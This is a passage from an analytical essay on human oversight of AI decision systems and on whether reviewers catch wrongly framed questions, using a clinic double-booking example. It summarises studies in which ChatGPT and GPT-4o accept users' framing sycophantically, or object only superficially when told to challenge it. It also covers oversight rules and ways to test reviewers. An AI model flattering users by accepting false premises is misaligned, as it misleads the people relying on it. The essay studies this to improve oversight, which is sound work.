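The ChatGPT result matters to buyers of such systems because a test through the API would have made the website that staff use look much better than it is. Companies often add instructions and other features to their chat products, but the study doesn't show which of them made the difference. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's default model while the researchers were still collecting answers, so the results don't describe a single, fixed product.

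The percentages are probably too high. GPT-4o, which did the scoring, counted 53 responses in a sample of 100 as accepting the framing, while two human annotators counted 31 and 36. The differences between API and website could still be about right if GPT-4o overcounted equally in both. The posts also all concern quarrels between individuals, where a model may be more likely to comfort the user than when reviewing a hospital's software.

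### Proposing another frame

Someone who rejects a premise still needs a better question. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model helps people find one. Its opening example is the story about the hotel's slow lifts, set in an office instead.

The researchers recruited 456 people through crowdsourcing platforms and kept 280 after quality checks. All had design experience, and about three-quarters had more than three years of it. Each participant received one of three problems. In one, an office's employees have always eaten lunch together, but there are now too many of them to agree on a restaurant. Participants had to restate the problem as a different one and suggest what kind of solution would follow. One of the better attempts treated choosing a restaurant as a game in which people earn points for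 voting and for joining outings.

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or to use GPT-4o in one of three ways.

| Condition | Participants | What GPT-4o did |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 62 | Nothing |
| Direct | 72 | Generated complete frames at the press of a button |
| Structured | 88 | Generated material for a nine-step method by the design scholar Kees Dorst, such as a list of the people affected, and then frames |
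| Free-form | 58 | Responded to whatever the participant asked |

Fifteen designers who had done well on a quiz about reframing then rated the frames for novelty and usefulness, without knowing which condition each came from. Neither rating differed significantly between people who used GPT-4o and people who worked alone, or between any two of the four conditions. The study was large enough to reliably detect a medium-sized effect, but it could have missed a small benefit. Another weakness is that the researchers excluded people who had a language model available but didn't use it, and the final groups differ considerably in size, so they may differ in other ways too.

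Participants nevertheless rated GPT-4o as good support for creative work, with average scores between 61 and 65 on a standard index. If an organisation asks its reviewers whether an AI adviser helped them think, they could answer enthusiastically even if their frames had not improved.

Among participants who used GPT-4o, those who had answered at least three of the five quiz questions correctly produced frames that the raters judged 12.5 per cent more novel than the others' frames. Among people working alone, the difference was not significant. Shin and colleagues conclude that using the model widens the gap between more and less competent designers. This conclusion is less secure than their main result because only 18 of the people working alone had done well on the quiz, too few to rule out a difference of the same size. The usefulness of the frames did not differ significantly with competence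 in any condition.

Of the 218 people who used GPT-4o, 93 reported difficulty building on its ideas. The most common complaints were that the ideas weren't novel, repeated each other or wouldn't solve the problem. One participant wrote that the model could come up with practical outcomes but didn't understand why the lunchtime culture was important, and a new frame that misses this kind of purpose is no better than the original.

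Oversight is harder than the experiment in one respect, because participants knew that the problem needed reframing, whereas a reviewer has to suspect it first. It is easier in another, because a reviewer's frame doesn't need to be novel. The clinic is missing taxi vouchers, for example, which probably wouldn't impress a panel of designers.

The study also used an older model, GPT-4o, which the researchers chose in August 2024, when it was among the best available. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a current model. If asked why patients miss appointments, a current model would probably mention transport, since much has been written about it, along with forgetfulness, cost, fear, childcare and shift work. The manager would still need the switchboard's notes to find out which of these keeps the most people away from this clinic.

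### Getting people to take a doubt seriously

Suppose the model does mention transport. The manager still has to take the idea seriously enough to open the notes.

One approach is to have a language model argue against the first system. In a 2024 experiment, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues added an AI devil's advocate to groups who were making decisions with an AI recommendation. They found some evidence that when the advocate argued against the recommendation, the groups relied on it more appropriately, which means following good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. This result therefore concerns output errors. In the clinic, an advocate that argued against "this patient won't come" might save a few patients from being double-booked, but nothing in that task would prompt it to bring up taxis. Its objections may also be easier to dismiss, like those of a human devil's advocate, because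 nobody in the room holds them.

Ian Drosos, Advait Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested provocations, which are short critiques of an AI system's suggestions that include alternatives. In their study, 24 people drew up shortlists with AI help, and the provocations led them to think more critically, including about their own thinking. In principle, a provocation could also be a critique of the criteria behind a shortlist, which would be closer to questioning the frame. But the study was small, and thinking more critically doesn't necessarily lead people to ask a better question.

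In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argued for a larger change, in which decision aids would stop making recommendations by default. Instead, the person would suggest hypotheses, and the system would give evidence for and against each. A receptionist could enter "this patient can't get here" and see what in the record supports or contradicts it. This avoids steering her towards an answer before she has thought about the case, and she can raise a possibility that the designers left out. But she has to think of it herself, and the system can only assess it if it has relevant evidence. A system with only attendance dates, ages and distances would have little evidence about whether the patient could come by bus.

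Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of the idea in 2024. People made more accurate decisions than they did when given recommendations, and they relied on the system less, although they ignored good evidence from it slightly more often. The researchers again measured answers to a fixed question.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Confirmation Bias*. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw the model's arguments for both answers. Those who saw the arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others and 75 per cent for the model alone. Seeing both sides did not make people more accurate than the model they were judging, though the experiment differed somewhat from Miller's proposal because participants could also ask the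 model for its opinion.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into or from Lojban, an invented language. They saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

People with the guiding questions were right 73 per cent of the time and people without them 74 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have made them right 75 per cent of the time. After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer.

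Checking could reveal a wrong answer, but it was less likely to reveal a framing error. A receptionist who spent 20 minutes checking whether a flagged patient was likely to miss his appointment would usually conclude, correctly, that he was.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed either working alone. On factual questions, participants who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who didn't. This suggests that many answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can improve accuracy without anyone scrutinising the model's answers. A reviewer who used it would defer to the system whenever she had no view of her own, and she is unlikely to have a view on a question she hasn't thought of.

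These experiments used models from 2023, lay participants and very simple procedures. Recchia and his co-authors warn against generalizing to more elaborate procedures, such as multi-round debates. Current models might write better guiding questions, but they would also be right more often, which could make people even more willing to accept their answers.

### Would a second model share the frame?

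If people find it hard to doubt an AI system's question, an organisation could have a second model examine it. The objection is that the second model will share the first one's frame, because it has learned from similar material and receives the same prompt. If the clinic sends it the day's 20 flags and asks it to check the predictions, it will look for flagged patients who are likely to turn up. Different models make many of the same mistakes on set questions, and here the mistake is in the question they both receive.

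In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 suggested guiding questions to help people check its own answers. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists judged that only 39 per cent of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55 per cent. This is only indirect evidence of a shared frame, because GPT-4 may have lacked the knowledge to identify its errors, and a different model might have had that knowledge.

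The reply to the objection is that the organisation decides what instructions and information the second model receives. Instructions clearly make some difference. ChatGPT's acceptance of users' framing differed by 30 percentage points between the API and the website, so training alone doesn't determine how readily a model accepts a frame. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to challenge the framing, it accepted the framing much less often. But when they read the responses, they found that its challenges were superficial and lacked the useful objections that people offered.

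A neutral question may work better than an instruction to object. In tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues, models agreed with false claims less often when the request didn't assume the claims were true. So the clinic should ask "Does double-booking get more patients treated?" rather than "Explain how double-booking gets more patients treated." This takes no extra work, but it works only for assumptions the prompt writer has recognised.

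Different information can help too. Wang and colleagues gave some models passages to read before judging a premise. With four relevant passages, the small model Llama 3 8B accepted 44 per cent of the true premises in the Wikidata set, up from 23 per cent with none, and it still rejected 95 per cent of the false ones. With every available passage, it accepted only 13 per cent of the true ones. Gemini 3 Flash, a more capable model, did slightly worse with the four passages than with none, and slightly better with web search. The right information seems to help most when a model doesn't already have it, and too much information can be worse than none, at least for a small model.

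The switchboard's notes aren't on the web, so the second model could find the clinic's error only if somebody gave it the notes and asked why patients go without treatment. Ideally, that person would also give it the clinic's purpose but not the list of flags. The model could then count the patients who had mentioned transport, and do it much faster than the receptionist could. However, a person who thinks of including the notes has already begun to doubt that attendance records are enough. The clinic could depend less on that person by routinely giving the second model a random sample of what patients have told staff, whatever the subject. None of these experiments tested this, and Llama's trouble with the full set of passages is a reason to try it on a small sample first.

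## Who can act on a doubt about the frame, and how can the review itself be tested?

The receptionist learned from her review that many flagged patients can't get to the clinic, but the booking system only lets her confirm or remove a flag. A patient with no bus misses the appointment either way, and removing the flag also leaves the slot empty.

What she can achieve depends on what else the clinic allows her to do.

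| Power | This patient | The next patient with no bus |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject the flag | Stays at home | Stays at home |
| Change the decision, for instance by booking a taxi | Gets seen | Depends on who is at the desk |
| Return the question to somebody who can change the target or the options | Probably stays at home | Gets seen, if that person agrees and acts |
| Suspend double-booking | Stays at home, and the slot stands empty | The same, until somebody finds a better plan |

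Returning a question means sending it back with a reason, such as "we predict who will be absent, but we need to know who would come if they had help". Unless somebody has a duty to reply, the returned question can easily be ignored.

### Correcting an action or the rule behind it

The organisational theorist Chris Argyris distinguished two responses to a mistake. In single-loop learning, people correct an action so that it meets an existing goal or rule. In double-loop learning, they also question the goal or rule. In a 1977 article, he compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns the heating on and off to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A thermostat capable of double-loop learning could also evaluate whether 68 was the right setting.

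When the receptionist removes a false flag, she corrects an action. If the manager raises the threshold for flagging a patient from a 70 to an 80 per cent risk of absence, that is still single-loop, because the clinic is only trying to predict absences better. The second loop begins when somebody asks whether absences are the right thing to predict.

Argyris thought that organisations discourage this kind of question. He described a company that lost more than $100 million on a product before its top managers dropped it, although at least five employees had known six years earlier that it was failing. Middle managers had softened the bad news as they passed it up. This is one story, told with hindsight, but it suggests an easy precaution, which is for the clinic to send the receptionist's objection in her own words straight to the person who has to answer it.

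Some formal powers also only seem to make a difference. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call these "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a right to object in a workplace that ignores objections by default. The comment box that several Allegheny hotline workers gave up using comes close to being one.

### Making the institution answer for the system

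Green (2021) doubts that stronger reviewers are the solution. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt.

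Most of Green's evidence concerns output errors, but one part of his argument applies directly to frames. Policymakers often defend a system that omits something important by saying that a human can add it. For example, they say a judge can override a risk score because the judge has to weigh more than the risk of reoffending. But Green cites experiments in which people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to everything else. The score draws attention away from the considerations the judge was supposed to add. He recommends changing the system so that it covers what the decision requires, or no longer using it.

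He also argues that oversight shifts the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a facial-recognition match, the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and criticised the investigators, though by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. That error was in the system's output, but people who choose a bad target for a system can use the same defence, because a reviewer will have approved each result.

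Even perfect reviewers would not answer this criticism. Green argues that if reviewers caught every wrong output, critics would find it harder to say that an agency should never have adopted the system.

He would therefore make agencies justify a high-stakes system before they use it. An agency would first rule out uses that violate basic rights. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the system is, including whether anyone can validly measure the outcome it predicts. If people are to oversee the system, the agency would need evidence that they can do so, starting with experiments on members of the public, then practitioners. It would publish the justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which city departments report to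 the council, which votes after a public meeting.

This would probably have helped with the care-management software, because a hospital that had to defend its target in writing would have needed to explain why predicted cost was a good measure of illness. Robodebt, however, did go to Cabinet for approval, in a submission that no longer mentioned the need for legislation. Advance approval helps only if the people giving it have the relevant information. Publication offers more protection, because it would have let welfare lawyers and claimants challenge income averaging before the first debt notice went out.

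A justification can also go out of date. If the clinic had written one in the autumn, when the bus was still running, it might have been right about why patients miss appointments. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use a system, but somebody must also be able to reopen the justification when one of its premises stops being true. Often only the people who handle individual cases will know when this happens.

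### Discretion and equal treatment

There is a good case for giving those people some freedom, because public policies often have vague or conflicting goals and no rule anticipates every situation. Green notes that front-line officials such as judges and social workers are legitimate partly because they can respond to the person in front of them. Most people would want a receptionist to book a taxi for a stranded patient.

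But discretion also lets officials treat similar people differently. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. The clinic could have a milder version of this problem, in which two patients from the same street get different care because one receptionist books taxis and her colleague doesn't.

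Her quiet solution also hides the fault in the frame. Absences fall a little because she helps some patients attend, so the manager sees no reason to add transport to the options.

Returning the question avoids much of this conflict, because any change that follows applies to everyone. The clinic could let the receptionist make exceptions for unusual patients, but require her to report the reason once the same exception comes up, say, three times in a month. She should still be able to act in the meantime, just as a hotline screener must be able to protect a child in danger while a committee reconsiders what the score should predict.

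### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, but that duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. According to the National Law Review, Annex III includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, and had been due to apply from August 2026. The 2028 date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

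The table groups the main provisions by what a reviewer could use them to challenge. It draws on the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26*, which give the text of the Act. A "provider" develops the system, and a "deployer" uses it.

| Provision | Requirement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 14(2) | Oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose, or misuse it in foreseeable ways | Harm, with the purpose taken as given |
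| 14(3) | Oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use | Context |
| 14(4)(a) | Reviewers can understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies | Mainly outputs |
| 14(4)(b) and (c) | Reviewers can stay aware of automation bias and interpret outputs correctly | Outputs |
| 14(4)(d) | Reviewers can decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | Outputs, one case at a time |
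| 14(4)(e) | Reviewers can interrupt the system | Operation of the whole system |
| 26(4) | Deployers who control the input data must ensure that it is relevant to the intended purpose | Evidence |
| 26(5) | Deployers must monitor the system using its instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider | Mainly operation, though it gives deployers a route back to the provider |

Read generously, the Act leaves some room for doubts about the frame, because what a score fails to measure is a limitation and a wrong target can harm people's health or rights. But the listed powers let a reviewer refuse an answer or stop the machine, and none lets her send the question back for revision. The provider also defines the intended purpose. According to the part of the Act's preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, overseers should ensure that people use systems as intended. A hospital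 that ranked patients by predicted cost, as the instructions described, would meet that expectation.

Another part of the Act comes closer to Green's proposal. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires public bodies to assess many kinds of high-risk system before first using them. They must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights, including which groups of people it is likely to affect.

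The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the American standards agency NIST in January 2023, gives more attention to purpose and context. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Map, an organisation documents what a system is for, where people will use it, which laws and expectations apply, what its limits are and whom it could affect. It also seeks views from outside the development team. By the end, it should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. This is the right point to question a frame, but the framework is voluntary, and an organisation can thoroughly document a bad target. The clinic, for example, could give "predict missed appointments" as a complete and accurate description of its system's purpose and still have the wrong target.

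### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that a reviewer must meet, beyond having legal power, to be effective. The reviewer must be able to make a relevant difference (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be able to choose an action and carry it out (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

The receptionist may satisfy all four conditions for output errors but fail two for the frame. She can remove a flag but can't change the target, and she may never see the switchboard's notes. Her intentions could also be a problem if the clinic assesses her by the number of filled slots. Sterz and colleagues give a similar example of a manager who has to invite the best job candidates while checking the selection for unfairness. They add that requiring reviewers to explain every override can make them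 more careful but can also discourage them from overriding.

On their account, the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible. So a reviewer with no power over the frame isn't responsible for it, which supports Green's complaint about blame.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers because one person rarely has all the necessary powers. In its medical example, a radiologist corrects a single scan report in real time. At the systemic layer, others look for patterns over days or weeks and can redesign or retrain the system. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. A reviewer who finds a risk she can't deal with flags it to another layer, which is close to returning the question.

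The framework also separates three reasons why monitoring can fail: the information is missing, the reviewer doesn't notice it, or she misinterprets it. In the care-management programme, the doctors lacked the comparison across patients, so training them to look harder would have achieved little. But Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as comparing a system with benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms. If the benchmark comes from the same frame as the system, as "accuracy in predicting absence" does, monitoring at the systemic layer won't reveal the problem either. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These exercises show that the template can expose gaps in an organisation's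 plans, but they didn't measure whether reviewers then caught more errors.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that human review can be purely nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend a form field where reviewers justify the decision in their own words. The same form could hold the statement of purpose from the clinic's review. The paper is a perspective and doesn't test these recommendations.

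### Why override rates are a poor test

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, does not show whether they catch frame errors, though an organisation will probably start with it because the figure is already available. Suppose the receptionist removes two of the day's 20 flags because the patients phoned to confirm, and a colleague with the same 20 flags removes two because the patients have no bus. Both have an override rate of 10 per cent, but only the colleague has noticed anything about the frame.

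Recording the reasons would distinguish the two, but it wouldn't reveal what both missed. An approval looks the same in the record whether the frame was sound or the reviewer failed to see that it was wrong. To calculate the share of frame errors that reviewers miss, somebody has to know the total from another source.

Pressure to override the system more often could make decisions worse. Green found guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if humans agree with the system too often. A clinic could satisfy this guidance by having its staff reject good predictions at random.

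Checklists have a similar weakness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares them with tests of what reviewers do. An auditor can quickly confirm that staff have had training and that a stop button exists, but this doesn't establish that oversight works. In a test, reviewers monitor a system for a set time while researchers observe whether they detect bad outputs and intervene correctly. Testing costs more, requires people who know how to run such studies, and may need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. The paper presents no test results, and the tests it describes would mainly measure how well reviewers handle output errors.

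### Planting misframed cases

An organisation could test whether reviewers catch framing errors by borrowing a method from airport security, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to see whether screeners notice. It would mix invented cases that contain framing errors with real cases, and count how many of the invented ones the reviewers caught.

In each planted case, the system's answer should be right and the question wrong. If the answer were wrong too, a reviewer could reject it without thinking about the frame. At the clinic, the test designers might invent a patient whom the system correctly flags as likely to miss her appointment, with a note in her file that her bus no longer runs. They would also write a matching case with a sound frame, identical except that the note says she has moved away and registered elsewhere, so giving her slot to somebody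 else is a good decision. Before the test, they would write down the clinic's purpose and the fact that shows the question doesn't fit it. A reviewer would score a catch only if she named the problem, because she could remove the flag for another reason.

The authors should insert the cases before any software decides what a human sees, because the software's set-up can greatly affect how many cases reach a reviewer. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight reasonable set-ups with similar accuracy (68.2 to 70.3 per cent). A rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a human would have referred between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of them, depending on the set-up. If misframed cases reached reviewers at those rates, and reviewers caught half of those they saw, the whole process would catch between less than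 0.5 per cent and about 20 per cent of misframed cases.

The authors will sometimes disagree about whether a case is misframed, especially when people dispute the purpose. Dropping those cases can make the result look better than it is. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the measured accuracy of her main set-up rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although no answers had changed. In a frame test, the undisputed cases would probably be the most obvious ones, so the test should include the disputed cases and report them separately.

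Testing reviewers on single files can't show whether they would notice faults that appear only in totals. Testing whether doctors would notice that cost was a poor measure of illness would require giving them several hundred records, a statement of the programme's purpose, and time to compare the two.

### What 6 out of 40 would mean

Suppose the clinic plants 40 misframed cases and the staff catch six. The catch rate is 15 per cent, but 40 cases is a small sample. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

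(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.15), n is the number of cases (40), and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, which gives an interval from about 7 to 29 per cent. The Wilson formula is useful for small samples because it still gives a sensible interval when reviewers catch nothing. With no catches out of 40, its upper limit is about 9 per cent, whereas the simplest textbook formula gives a rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

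So the clinic could conclude that its staff miss most errors of the kinds it planted, but it couldn't conclude much about a new procedure. If the staff adopted the hour-long review and then caught 12 of 40 similar cases, the rate would have doubled, but a difference that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten if the review had no effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 15 to 30 per cent, the clinic would need about 120 planted cases under each procedure.

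These calculations treat the cases as independent. If one receptionist reviewed all 40, the result would mostly reflect her performance. She may also start looking for bus notes after she finds the first, so it is better to spread a few varied cases across many reviewers and several months.

### How many real flags would be right

A catch rate doesn't measure how often reviewers object to sound cases. Suppose 2 per cent of real cases are misframed, and reviewers catch half of those but also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the sound ones. Among 1,000 cases, they would catch ten of the 20 misframed cases and flag 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only ten of the 59 flags, or about 17 per cent, would be right.

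| Cases that are misframed | Misframed cases caught | Sound cases flagged | Flags per 1,000 cases | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 59 | 17% |
| 2% | 15% | 5% | 52 | 6% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 20 | 51% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 95 | 53% |

The second row uses the catch rate from the 40 planted cases. All the other rates are invented, and the share of misframed cases is the hardest to determine.

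A much larger share of flags would be right in the test itself. With 40 misframed cases, 40 sound twins and the rates in the first row, reviewers would raise 20 correct flags and two false ones, making 91 per cent of flags correct. An organisation therefore has to recalculate this figure using its best guess about how many real cases are misframed. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of misframed cases in real work. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for an object missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent of the time when only one in a hundred did. Reviewers who seldom meet frame errors may well stop looking for them, although spotting such an error is a different task from finding an object in an image.

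### Who should deal with the false alarms

If 49 out of 59 flags are wrong, somebody has to sort through them. The receptionist is a poor choice because if she has to spend an hour investigating every doubt, she will soon raise fewer of them. The person who bought the system understands it better but has a reason to dismiss criticism. The job fits best in Gaube's systemic layer, with somebody who can see all the cases, has no stake in the current target, and can require the target's owner to respond.

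That person can begin by grouping the flags by reason. If the ten correct ones all mention transport and the false alarms give 30 different reasons, one look at the switchboard's notes could confirm all ten. But a common misunderstanding among staff would also produce a large group, and an important fault that only one reviewer noticed would be checked last. So the handler should also check a few of the single flags and tell each reviewer what happened to her flag.

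A review may be good enough if 17 per cent of its flags are correct. Checking 59 flags at 15 minutes each takes about 15 hours. If the flags concerned output errors, that work would correct ten cases. But a correct flag about the frame can change the decision for every later patient with the same problem, and on the clinic's figures nine such patients miss their appointments every day.

### Errors that nobody thought to plant

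Planted cases measure how well reviewers find the frame errors that the test designers imagined. If nobody at the clinic had thought of transport, none of the planted cases would involve it, and the staff could catch all 40 without ever offering a patient a taxi. Reviewers may also learn what a planted case looks like, so a high score might only mean that they can recognize one.

People writing test cases can widen the range by using frame errors found elsewhere, such as income averaging or cost used as a measure of illness. They can also ask patients or switchboard staff to write some cases. Another approach is to draw real cases at random and follow them up according to the purpose instead of the target, for example by phoning absent patients to ask whether they got treatment and what stopped them from coming. If the questions are open enough, this can reveal a problem that none of the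 case writers had imagined.

An organisation with many systems could also estimate how many frame errors remain undiscovered, using a method software engineers apply to bugs. Two teams examine the same systems separately. Suppose the first finds 12 frame errors, the second finds 10, and four are on both lists. The second team has found a third of the errors the first team found. If it found a third of all the errors, the total is 30. Together the teams have found 18, so about 12 remain.

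This works only if the teams search independently, which teams that share a frame don't do. If the two teams had found eight errors in common instead of four, the estimated total would be only 15, and they would have found 14 of them. Two teams of managers could easily produce that reassuring result, so at least one team should include people who depend on the decisions.
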